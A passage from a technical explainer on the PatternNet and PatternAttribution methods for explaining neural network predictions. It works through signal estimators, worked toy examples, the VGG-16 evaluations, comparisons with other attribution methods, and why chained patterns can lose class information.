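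cov[x, y] = π₊q₊ + (1 − π₊)q₋.

The term for the active group is q₊ = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y], and q₋ has E₋ in place of E₊. The same identity holds with S(x) in place of x. One way to make the two covariances equal is to match these terms group by group. For the active group this requires

E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] = E₊[S(x)y] − E₊[S(x)]E[y].

Inserting S(x) = a₊y turns the right side into a₊(E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y]). Because y = w·x, the factor in parentheses equals w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]). Dividing by it gives

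a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y])).

The denominator is the numerator's dot product with w, so w·a₊ = 1 and the estimated signal always accounts for the full output. The formula for a₋ is the same, with E₋ in place of E₊.

Both formulas contain the overall average E[y], not the average within the group, because the derivation starts from the covariance over all inputs. A pattern is therefore not the slope that a separate regression on the active inputs would give.

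signxai, a Python package with a port of the pattern code from the explanation library iNNvestigate, computes the averages the same way. It averages x and xy over the active cases and y over all cases, then divides by the product with w. It leaves the bias out of y, but decides which cases are active from the layer's actual output, which includes the bias. A neuron with a positive bias can therefore have active cases with a negative w·x. This does not affect the proof that w·a₊ = 1, which works for any way of dividing the inputs into groups.

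### An example with two regimes

Suppose a neuron has the filter w = (1, −1), and y takes the values 1, 3, −1 and −3 equally often. The distractor's strength e is +1 or −1, also equally often and independently of y. The input is

- x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1) when y is positive
- x = y(0, −1) + e(1, 1) when y is negative

For example, two neighboring pixels might share a brightness e, with either the left or the right one brighter than e by |y|. The neuron subtracts the right pixel from the left, so w·x = y in both cases, and it fires when the left pixel is brighter.

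For the linear pattern, note that y averages zero, so cov[x, y] = E[xy]. The terms with e average out. For the first input this leaves (1 + 9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.5, and for the second (0 + 0 − 1 − 9)/4 = −2.5. The variance of y is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Hence

a = (2.5, −2.5)/5 = (0.5, −0.5).

This is the filter's own direction, so the linear and filter-based estimators are identical here. It is an average of the two true patterns, (1, 0) and (0, −1), and matches neither. This pattern would mean that each positive output comes with both a brighter left pixel and a darker right one, but the two changes never occur together once the shared brightness is removed.

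The two-component estimator finds both patterns. Among the active inputs, E₊[xy] = ((1 + 9)/2, 0) = (5, 0), and the second term vanishes because E[y] = 0. The product of (5, 0) with w is 5, so a₊ = (1, 0). Among the inactive inputs, E₋[xy] = (0, −5), whose product with w is also 5, so a₋ = (0, −1).

| y | Input | Linear signal | Linear residual | Two-component signal | Two-component residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
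| 3 | (3 + e, e) | (1.5, −1.5) | (1.5 + e, 1.5 + e) | (3, 0) | (e, e) |
| 1 | (1 + e, e) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5 + e, 0.5 + e) | (1, 0) | (e, e) |
| −1 | (e, 1 + e) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5 + e, 0.5 + e) | (0, 1) | (e, e) |
| −3 | (e, 3 + e) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (1.5 + e, 1.5 + e) | (0, 3) | (e, e) |

The linear residual does not correlate with y, so its ρ is 1, but it still contains information about y. Its entries are −0.5 or 1.5 when |y| = 1, and 0.5 or 2.5 when |y| = 3. These values determine |y| but not whether the neuron fired, because y and −y leave the same residual.

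This last fact depends on the symmetry of the outputs. If the largest output is 5 instead of 3, the linear pattern becomes roughly (0.66, −0.34). Each entry of the residual then averages 1.03 when the neuron fires and 1.31 when it does not. The residual now partly indicates whether the neuron fires, as Kindermans and colleagues feared, but it is still uncorrelated with y.

### When two patterns are worse than one

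Kindermans and colleagues state that the two-component estimator reduces to the linear one when input and output are linearly related, and that it therefore solves their toy example. This is true if the distractor has a mean of zero, but not in general.

Take the original toy model, x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1) for every y, with the same four outputs but with e equal to 0 or 2. The distractor now averages 1. The linear pattern is still (1, 0), because covariances ignore averages. For the active inputs, E₊[xy] = (5 + 2, 2) = (7, 2), so that

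a₊ = (7, 2)/5 = (1.4, 0.4).

The pattern for the inactive inputs is (0.6, −0.4). This pattern and the one for the active inputs satisfy w·a = 1, but both include part of the distractor's average. The residual is (e − 0.4|y|)(1, 1), which contains information about |y| that the linear residual, e(1, 1), does not. The two-component estimator still has a ρ of 1.

This happens because the estimator has two slopes but no constant term to absorb the average. In this example, subtracting each input's average beforehand would restore (1, 0) for both patterns, but neither the printed formula nor the code in signxai does this. Distractors with a nonzero average are probably common above the first layer of a ReLU network, because the inputs to a neuron there are usually the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. Whether separate patterns help or hurt depends on how much the signal's direction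 changes between the groups in trained networks.

### The measurements on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues measured ρ throughout a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. VGG-16 has 13 *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by three *dense* layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the layer below.

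They computed the patterns on the first half of the training images, fitted v on the second half, and measured the correlations on the 50,000 validation images, which they had used for neither step. An estimator therefore could not score well merely by overfitting one sample.

Computing the patterns directly from the formulas took three to four hours on four graphics processors. Measuring ρ was slower because it needs a separate regression for every neuron's weight vector. Kindermans and colleagues solved these regressions approximately by gradient descent on small batches of images, which took about a day for each estimator. An imperfect v gives a lower correlation than the best v would, so, apart from sampling error, this procedure can overstate an estimator's quality but not understate it.

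The baseline signal estimators used random directions and removed almost none of the correlation between the residual and y, as expected from the example with the always-zero input. A random direction almost always has a component along which the data hardly vary, and y can be recovered from the residual along that component.

The filter-based estimator removed some of the correlation in the first layer. In higher layers it removed much less and was not much better than random directions. The two learned estimators, linear and two-component, did far better throughout the network. They performed about equally well in the convolutional layers, with one exception, and the two-component estimator was the best in the dense layers.

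Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a network's weights do not correspond to what its neurons detect, and that the assumption behind DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation is therefore invalid. The filters' poor scores support the claim that the weights point in a different direction from what the neurons detect, but they do not show that structured distractors are the cause. The filter (1, −1, 0.01) also scored zero, because of its 0.01 weight, which canceled nothing. Training puts little pressure on small weights along directions with little variation, and any that remain could push a real filter's score toward the random baseline in the same way.

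The higher score in the first layer is also ambiguous. Kindermans and colleagues take it as a sign that filters and patterns are similar there. It could also come from a strong distractor, which raised the score of a wrong estimate in the toy model with variance 25. Neighboring pixels in photographs share much of their brightness, and this shared brightness is a strong distractor for a filter that detects edges.

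### Why did the linear estimator fall short in the dense layers?

The dense-layer result is hard to explain. Kindermans and colleagues report that the linear estimator left considerable correlation in the residual there, yet they derived this estimator by setting the covariance between the residual and w·x to zero. Given enough data, no weighted sum of the residual can then correlate with w·x, whatever the neuron or the distribution of its inputs. The two-component estimator satisfies the same condition, so by the formula for ρ, both estimators should score 1 in every layer.

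One possible explanation is that the measurement used the ReLU output, max(0, w·x), instead of w·x. Another is that it included only inputs that activated the neuron. The example with two regimes shows how each choice would affect the scores. The last row applies the active pattern (1, 0) to every input.

| Estimator | ρ with w·x, all inputs | ρ with max(0, w·x), all inputs | ρ with w·x, active inputs only |
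|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (same as filter-based here) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Two-component | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active pattern for all inputs | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1 |

Either choice would lower the linear estimator's score below the two-component estimator's, as in the dense layers. The similar scores in the convolutional layers would then mean that the signal's direction differs less between active and inactive inputs in those layers.

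A third possibility is estimation error. Patterns fitted on one set of images leave a small covariance on another, and the regression for v can combine thousands of these errors into a noticeable correlation. As a rule of thumb, the square of this correlation is about the number of inputs divided by the number of images. Half of the ImageNet training set is about 640,000 images, and each neuron in the first dense layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, so the correlation would be about 0.2 in that layer. It would be about 0.08 in the other two dense layers, which have 4,096 inputs per neuron. The measured values would be somewhat lower because v also contains errors.

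Estimation error would also explain why the problem appeared in the dense layers, since a convolutional filter gets many samples from each image. But it doesn't clearly explain why the two-component estimator would do better, because that estimator has twice as many patterns to fit, each from only part of the data.

The published formula for ρ uses w·x, which is evidence against using the rectified output. However, Kindermans and colleagues justify the second pattern by saying that the residual would otherwise show whether the neuron fired, a concern that makes most sense if the output of interest is rectified. Example code for the two methods does not settle the question. notebook.community's *PatternNet and PatternLRP* applies ready-made VGG-16 patterns to a photograph, and signxai computes patterns from data, but neither calculates ρ.

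If the dense-layer measurement used the rectified output or only the active inputs, the result is evidence that signals in these layers change direction when a neuron switches on, and that a single pattern mixes those directions together. If the leftover correlation was mostly estimation error, the linear pattern may be just as good, and has the advantage of not absorbing the distractor's average.

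## PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A pattern describes a single neuron, so Kindermans and colleagues explain a whole network by chaining the patterns in a backward pass. PatternNet estimates the signal in the input, and PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of that signal contributes to the output.

### The two procedures

Both methods start by computing the patterns, which takes place once per trained network:

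1. Run the network on a large set of inputs, such as its training images.
2. For every neuron, keep running averages of x and xy over the inputs with w·x > 0, and of y over all inputs.
3. Compute a₊ from these averages.

Explaining one image then takes three more steps:

1. Run the network forward and note which ReLUs are active.
2. Choose an output neuron and set its score to its activation. All other outputs get a score of zero.
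3. Work backward through the layers as if computing the gradient, but replace each weight vector w with a₊ for PatternNet, or with the elementwise product w ⊙ a₊ for PatternAttribution.

The backward pass does not use the second pattern, a₋, because inactive neurons pass nothing on. In the code in Alber's (2019) *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, PatternAttribution changes one function of PatternNet so that it multiplies the stored patterns by the filters.

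Researchers display PatternNet's result as a color picture and PatternAttribution's as a heat map.

Kindermans and colleagues computed the patterns for VGG-16 in three to four hours, whereas training such a network takes several days. Each explanation then takes a single backward pass. In Alber's examples, Integrated Gradients needs 32 gradient computations per image. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the image, needs 1,000 predictions.

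### Learning the root point

PatternAttribution is also a form of Deep Taylor Decomposition, which explains a neuron by comparing its input x with a root point x₀ where the neuron's output is zero. According to *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), the root point is the only free variable, and a good one removes the detected object from the image and leaves the rest unchanged. One candidate is the root nearest to x. For a linear neuron, this root is reached by moving from x along w, which gives the filter-based rule.

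PatternAttribution moves along the pattern instead:

x₀ = x − a(w·x).

This is a root because w·a = 1, so w·x₀ = w·x − w·x = 0. Inserting it into the Deep Taylor rule for a neuron with score r gives

w ⊙ (x − x₀) r / (w·x) = w ⊙ a(w·x) r / (w·x) = (w ⊙ a) r.

The neuron's output cancels, so the backward pass needs only the fixed product w ⊙ a₊. For the toy input x = (2.5, 2) with filter (1, −1), the z-rule's root point is (0, 0), the nearest root is (2.25, 2.25), and PatternAttribution's root point is (2, 2). Only the last equals the distractor, because PatternAttribution learns its root point from the data.

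*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) adds the condition that the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, a connected region where the gradient is constant. Outside this region, the approximation error is unbounded. For a single neuron, PatternAttribution's root point lies on the edge of the region, which causes no problem. In higher layers, however, the root point x₀ is a list of activations that the layer below may be unable to produce.

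### A network with two layers

The toy inputs are two neighboring pixels, x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e. The value of y is 1, 3, −1 or −3 and the value of e is 1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Hidden neuron A computes 2(x₁ − x₂) and hidden neuron B computes 2(x₂ − x₁), each followed by a ReLU. The output is the sum of their activations, 2|y|, which measures the contrast between the pixels.

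The formula for a₊ gives the pattern (½, 0) for A and (−½, 0) for B. For the output neuron, A's activation averages 2, the output averages 4, and their product averages 10, so the numerator for A is 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. By symmetry, the numerator for B is also 2. Dividing each numerator by their sum, 4, gives the pattern (½, ½).

When y = 3 and e = 1, the input is (4, 1), A's activation is 6, B is inactive, and the output is 6.

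| Step | Gradient | PatternNet | PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the output | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Scores sent to A and B | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| After the ReLUs | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Factor for A's inputs | (2, −2) | (½, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Result | (2, −2) | (1.5, 0) | (3, 0) |

Both pattern methods correctly assign zero to the suppressor x₂. But the true signal is (3, 0) and the ideal attribution is (6, 0), so both results are half the correct size. The output's pattern describes an average over all inputs, and on average A and B contribute equally. Half of the score therefore goes to B, where the inactive ReLU sets it to zero. In Deep Taylor terms, the root point for the output neuron is (6, 0) − 6(½, ½) = (3, −3), and a ReLU cannot output −3. The z-rule avoids this loss because it divides the score in proportion to the actual contributions, and an inactive neuron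 contributes nothing.

If every part of the image lost the same share, the heat map would look the same, because it shows only relative values. In a larger network, though, different parts can lose different shares.

Chaining patterns can also give credit to a suppressor, even in a network without ReLUs. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. This equals x₁ − x₂, so the network computes the same function as the original toy model. Let y and e have variance 1. Since h₁ = y + 2e and h₂ = e, only h₁ varies with the output, and the output's pattern is (1, 0). The pattern of h₁ is

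(cov[x₁, h₁], cov[x₂, h₁]) / var[h₁] = (3, 2)/5 = (0.6, 0.4).

Both methods therefore return (0.6y, 0.4y), although they return (y, 0) for the same function in a single layer. The distractor e is part of what h₁ detects, and only the next layer cancels it. The methods are theoretically sound for one linear layer but not for a chain of them, although Kindermans and colleagues describe them as sound for linear models.

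### The image-degradation test

Kindermans and colleagues tested whole heat maps by erasing parts of images. They divided each ImageNet validation image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by total attribution. Starting with the highest-ranked patch, they replaced 100 patches, about 16% of the image, one at a time with each patch's average color. After each replacement, they recorded VGG-16's confidence in its original prediction. The faster the confidence falls, the better the heat map has identified the patches that the network relies on.

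Confidence fell much faster with the two-component estimator than with any other. The identity estimator came second, slightly ahead of the filter-based one, followed by the linear estimator and then a random order of patches.

The linear estimator's poor result is awkward for the theory, because this estimator uses the original neuroimaging formula and scored far higher than the filter-based estimator on the quality measure ρ. A high ρ for individual neurons evidently does not guarantee a good explanation of the network.

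One possible reason is that patterns that suit each neuron separately can combine badly, as in the linear example above. Another is that every backward pass starts in the dense layers, where the linear estimator left considerable correlation in the residual. Errors in these layers affect the scores in all the layers below.

The test supports the conclusion that a₊ works better than the alternatives in this kind of backward pass, which is narrower than Kindermans and colleagues' claim that it confirms VGG-16 has to cancel distractors. The reason for a₊'s advantage is also uncertain, because a₊ differs from the linear pattern both in describing only the active inputs and in absorbing part of the distractor's average. Computing the pattern from an ordinary regression on the active inputs would separate the two effects.

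PatternNet produced images close to the originals without the additional ReLUs of DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. These images are weaker evidence, because the identity estimator reproduces the original exactly, and Kindermans and colleagues themselves call its result uninformative about how the network operates.

### What patch removal measures

Removing a patch shows whether the network's output depends on it, but not where the signal is. In the toy model with x = (2.5, 2), the output is 0.5. If both inputs have mean zero, replacing the suppressor x₂ with its mean raises the output to 2.5, and replacing x₁ with its mean lowers it to −2. Both changes are large, so a heat map could do well on this test by marking the suppressor.

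Patch removal also creates images unlike any in the training data. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restricting the Flow* that small changes can disrupt a network's output, so removing a patch can affect the output even if the patch contains no meaningful information. Researchers can avoid unfamiliar images by retraining the network after each removal, but suppressors still count as important. Without x₂, a retrained toy model would explain only half of the variance of y.

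The test also follows only the class the network originally predicted, so a heat map that looked the same for every class could still score well. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) argues that many methods with altered backward rules produce such heat maps.

### Comparisons with other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared PatternAttribution with a wider range of methods on VGG-16, using patterns supplied by Kindermans and colleagues. They removed image patches in two orders, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, so a good heat map must also assign low relevance to regions the network doesn't need. In a separate test, they counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object, using 11,849 images in which the box covered less than a third of the picture.

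| Method | Removal score, 8 × 8 patches | Removal score, 14 × 14 patches | Share of top pixels in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
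| Information bottleneck | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

The information bottleneck is Schulz and colleagues' own method, which adds noise inside the network and measures how much information from each region the prediction needs. They tuned its settings on the removal score, so the first two columns favor it. PatternAttribution does about as well as SmoothGrad. Guided Backpropagation has higher removal scores, even though Kindermans and colleagues consider its assumption about the signal invalid. They did not include it in their own test. The box test slightly favors PatternAttribution, but an object's box is only a rough guide to the signal, since the background can also contain information about the class.

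Schulz and colleagues also tested whether heat maps change when the network's weights are randomized, but they left out PatternAttribution because every randomized network would need new patterns. This gap is important because *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* notes that methods with altered backward rules often produce nearly identical heat maps after the weights are randomized.

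### Shifting the inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether an explanation changes when only the encoding of the data changes. Most of them had also worked on PatternNet, so this is not an independent test. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network that takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If the inputs shift by a vector m, subtracting w·m from the constant term of each first-layer neuron, where w is the neuron's weight vector, cancels the shift. The two networks then have identical weights, gradients and predictions.

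When the researchers added a constant to every image, the heat maps from the z-rule and from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changed. Those from Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline did not, because the value for black shifts along with the other pixels. But when the researchers added a checkered pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in those heat maps too. PatternNet's result did not change under the constant shift, and PatternAttribution's did not change under either shift.

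Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues explain that PatternAttribution relies on covariance, which ignores constant shifts. This holds for the linear pattern but not for a₊. Replacing x with x + m in the formula for a₊ adds m(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator, which is zero only in special cases. In the earlier single-neuron example, raising the distractor's average from 0 to 1, which shifts both inputs by 1, changed a₊ from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.4). PatternAttribution would then give (1.4y, −0.4y) instead of (y, 0). The heat maps in the experiment would still be identical if both networks used the same stored patterns. The paper attributes PatternNet's success to the network and pattern weights being the same, which suggests that both networks did use the same patterns.

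### Flat regions and Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

PatternAttribution also fails where the output stops responding to the input. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, demonstrate this with inputs x = z(1, 0) + e(1, 1) and a network that computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ + x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z).

The output rises with z until z = 1 and then stays at 1. Beyond that point the hidden neuron is inactive, so PatternAttribution assigns zero to both inputs even though the output is 1. Integrated Gradients still assigns a nonzero attribution there because it averages gradients along a line that starts where the neuron is active, but it assigns some of that attribution to x₂.

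Schwarzenberg and Castle combine the two methods by replacing the ordinary gradient in Integrated Gradients with the pattern-based one. In this network, the pattern-based gradient is (1, 0) while the hidden neuron is active. With a zero baseline and z = 1.5, the neuron is active for the first two thirds of the line, which gives the following results:

| Input | Output | PatternAttribution | Integrated Gradients | Combined method |
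|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5: (2, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1.33, −0.33) | (1.33, 0) |
| e = −0.5: (1, −0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0) |

The combined method gives credit to x₁ and none to x₂ on the flat region, as intended. However, it multiplies by the input, which brings the distractor back into the score for x₁. The two inputs have the same z and output, but one score is twice the other.

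Schwarzenberg and Castle also repeated the patch-removal test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The combined method made VGG-16's confidence fall faster than any of nine alternatives. PatternAttribution did better than plain Integrated Gradients and about as well as Guided Backpropagation and several methods that average gradients, which agrees fairly well with Schulz and colleagues' results. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that different settings for the methods with adjustable parameters could change the ranking.

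### Software and later use

In *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) released a Python library with the first reference implementation of both methods. They report that it can compute patterns for a dataset the size of ImageNet in less than an hour on one graphics processor. The library made explanation methods easier to compare, but extending the pattern methods to other kinds of network takes additional work. For example, Schulz and colleagues could not test PatternAttribution on the ResNet-50 network because their implementation did not support skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer.

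Researchers also used the library to bring the methods back to brain recordings. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, recorded electrical brain activity from 88 young people, 40 of them with autism, while they looked at faces. A convolutional network predicted which of four emotions each face showed. To compare explanation methods, the researchers removed the parts of the recordings that each method ranked highest and retrained the network.

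PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP all highlighted activity more than half a second after the face appeared, in line with earlier research. In the retraining test, however, accuracy loss did not differ significantly between PatternNet and random removal. The best method varied with the amount removed. Mayor-Torres and colleagues recommend trying a variant of SmoothGrad first because it is the easiest to implement.

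Recent comparisons often omit the pattern methods. For example, *Feature salience* (2026) examines whether explanations highlight informative features or merely conspicuous ones. It tests DeConvNet, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP and Gradient SHAP.

Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no application of PatternNet or PatternAttribution to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), however, describes LRP as widely applied to such models, and *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) uses LRP on transformers trained on brain recordings.

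The pattern methods would need new rules for transformers. Kindermans and colleagues restrict their analysis to neurons with fixed weights, followed at most by a ReLU, max-pooling or a softmax. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions using weights that they compute anew for each input, so this step has no fixed filter for which to compute a pattern. Transformers also use skip connections throughout.

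## Why a chain of patterns can lose the class being explained

PatternNet and PatternAttribution explain each neuron separately and chain the results from the output back to the input. Both assume that correct explanations of the neurons add up to a correct explanation of the network. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf challenge this assumption for these two methods and several others with altered backward rules. They argue that the choice of output matters less with each layer the scores pass through. By the time the scores reach the pixels, the heat maps for "cat" and "dog" can be almost identical.

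### The backward pass as a product of matrices

Each step of the backward pass multiplies a list of scores by a matrix. Let the columns of W_l be the filters of layer l, and let M_l be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The gradient for class k is then

W₁M₁W₂M₂ ⋯ Wₙvₖ,

where vₖ has a 1 for class k and a 0 for every other class. PatternNet replaces each W with the matrix A of patterns, and PatternAttribution replaces it with the elementwise product W ⊙ A.

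The product of all the matrices to the left of vₖ, called C, depends on the network and the image but not on the class. The heat maps for two classes can therefore differ only if C sends their starting vectors in different directions.

A matrix has *rank 1* if all its columns are multiples of one vector. Such a matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c is that vector and γ lists the multiples. Multiplying it by any v gives c(γ·v), a multiple of c. With c = (2, 1) and γ = (3, 5), the first class gets the scores (6, 3) and the second gets (10, 5). Software usually scales heat maps to a fixed range before displaying them, so the two pictures look the same. After scaling, the class can affect only the picture's sign, which changes if γ·v is negative.

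*Rank-1 convergence* is the tendency of a long product of matrices to approach rank 1, even if none of the matrices has rank 1.

### The shrinking cone

The proof by Sixt and colleagues applies to the *z⁺-rule*, a version of LRP that uses only positive contributions. A neuron with score r passes r(wᵢxᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ(wₖxₖ)⁺ to input i, where ⁺ replaces negative values with zero, so the rule's matrices have no negative entries. Deep Taylor Decomposition uses this rule in layers whose inputs come from ReLUs.

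The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns, the product of the sequence has rank 1. The columns of the first matrix, drawn as arrows, span a cone. Each column of the product of the first two matrices is a sum of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further matrix gives a cone inside the previous one, so the largest angle between two columns can never increase. The proof shows that under the theorem's conditions this angle approaches zero, so the cones shrink toward a single direction.

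A small example, a stack of identical two-neuron layers, shows how fast this can happen. In each layer, one neuron passes 70% of its score to the first input and 30% to the second, and the other neuron does the reverse. The last column of the table uses the same numbers with one minus sign.

| Number of layers | Angle for columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | Angle for columns (0.7, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.7) |
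|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44° | 90° |
| 2 | 18° | 90° |
| 4 | 2.9° | 90° |
| 8 | 0.08° | 90° |

Negative entries let contributions cancel, which can keep the columns apart. The gradient contains entries of both signs and does not converge in practice.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the matrices were non-negative and half of their entries were zero, seven multiplications reduced the product to a single direction, within the computer's numerical precision.

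Convolutional layers converge more slowly than dense ones. If a layer processes each position of the image separately, scores from different positions never mix. Each position then converges to its own direction, but the output can still make whole regions brighter or darker. Larger filters overlap and mix the positions. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few layers are enough to mix scores from the whole image.

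### Why patterns point in similar directions

PatternNet's matrices can contain negative entries, so the theorem does not cover them. Sixt and colleagues give a different argument, based on the formula a = cov[h]w / (w·cov[h]w), where h is the input to the layer. They point out that multiplying w by cov[h] is one step of *power iteration*, which finds the direction in which data vary most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the covariance matrix and rescaling the result.

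To see why it works, take the principal components of the data, u₁, u₂ and so on. These are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without being correlated, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. If the filter is w = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, then

cov[h]w = λ₁c₁u₁ + λ₂c₂u₂ + ….

Each component grows in proportion to its variance, so the result leans toward u₁. The denominator in the pattern formula changes only the length.

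Suppose a linear classifier has two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, with variances 10 and 1. The score for class A is x₁ + x₂, and the score for class B is x₁ − x₂.

| | Class A | Class B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° |
| cov[h]w | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 11° |
| Pattern | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.91, −0.09) | 11° |
| Filter ⊙ pattern | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.91, 0.09) | 0° |

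PatternNet gives nearly the same picture for both classes, and PatternAttribution gives exactly the same one. These explanations are correct by the definitions of Kindermans and colleagues, because both scores vary mostly with x₁. But the difference between the scores is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so x₂ alone decides which class scores higher. PatternAttribution assigns 9% of the credit to x₂ for either class. If the output being explained is the difference, its filter is (0, 2), its pattern is (0, ½), and x₂ receives all the credit.

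Class information can therefore disappear in a single layer whose neurons all have correct explanations. A chain of layers can make the loss worse.

How closely a pattern aligns with the top component also depends on the filter. In the original toy model, when the distractor is very strong, its direction (1, 1) is almost exactly the top component. The pattern still stays at (1, 0), 45 degrees away, because the filter (1, −1) cancels the distractor. If the neurons of a real network all canceled the dominant variation this accurately, the power-iteration argument would not imply that their patterns converge.

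The argument also simplifies a₊, the pattern that both methods use for active neurons. In their derivation, Sixt and colleagues replace the average output over all inputs, E[y], with the average over the active ones, E₊[y]. The numerator of the original formula is

cov₊[h, y] + E₊[h](E₊[y] − E[y]),

where cov₊ is the covariance among the active inputs. Only the first term is a step of power iteration. The second points toward the average active input. Above the first layer, this average usually has no negative entries and is probably similar for many neurons. It would then pull their patterns even closer together. In the earlier example with a distractor that averages 1, the second term supplies (6, 2) of the numerator (7, 2).

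Measurements on VGG-16 support the conclusion for PatternNet. The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches different directions, ordered from largest to smallest. The ratio of the first to the second is infinite for a rank-1 matrix, 1 for the two filters in the table, and 10 for their patterns. Sixt and colleagues found a ratio above 6 for almost all the pattern matrices of VGG-16. If the most stretched directions of successive layers line up, the ratios multiply, so five layers with a ratio of 6 would have a combined ratio of 7,776. The measurements do not separate the effect of the top component from that of the average input.

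### What is known about PatternAttribution

For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues could not prove that products of the matrices W ⊙ A must converge, because existing theorems about elementwise products were insufficient. They again relied on singular values. The ratio was considerably larger for W ⊙ A than for the weights alone. They also examined matrices that measure how well the stretched directions of neighboring layers line up. For these, the ratio shrank with the plain weights but grew for some layers with PatternAttribution. They acknowledge that all these observations come from a single set of patterns.

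The theorem does apply to PatternAttribution in the special case where the inputs to every layer are uncorrelated. Each linear pattern then has the same signs as its filter, so the entries of W ⊙ A are never negative. Inactive neurons pass nothing on, so they can be dropped, leaving a product of non-negative matrices, and the cone shrinks as before.

Correlated inputs can produce negative entries. Suppose y and e have variance 1, and a neuron in the toy model has the filter (1, −0.5), which cancels only half of the distractor. Its pattern is (1.2, 0.4), so PatternAttribution distributes the neuron's score to the inputs in the proportions (1.2, −0.2). The second entry is negative because the second input has a negative weight but a positive correlation with the neuron's output. Such entries could slow or prevent convergence. Their number and size depend on the network and the data, so a single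 set of patterns is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

### Earlier warnings

Two studies from 2018 had already raised doubts about methods with altered backward rules. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that an explanation is useful for debugging only if it depends on the network's parameters, because these contain what the network has learned. In their *randomization test*, they compared heat maps before and after replacing the weights with random values, both cumulatively across layers and one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained the network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, among those that failed.

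In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel analyzed a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a dense output layer. They proved that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, an error below 0.1 requires on the order of a thousand filters. The ordinary gradient of the same network looks like random noise. DeConvNet also returns noise, but adding max-pooling makes it behave like Guided Backpropagation.

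Nie and colleagues saw similar behavior in a trained VGG-16. They used a photograph of a tabby cat and chose other classes to explain at random. The pictures from Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet hardly changed, but the saliency map changed greatly.

This failure differs from rank-1 convergence. Guided Backpropagation removes negative scores during its backward pass, so that pass is not a product of fixed matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* still attributes the behavior of both Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺-rule to the removal of negative terms, which works the same way with random weights. This account, which does not cover the pattern methods, holds that a heat map shows the information in the input that the network uses rather than a score for each pixel.

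### Tests of class sensitivity

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on 200 validation images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

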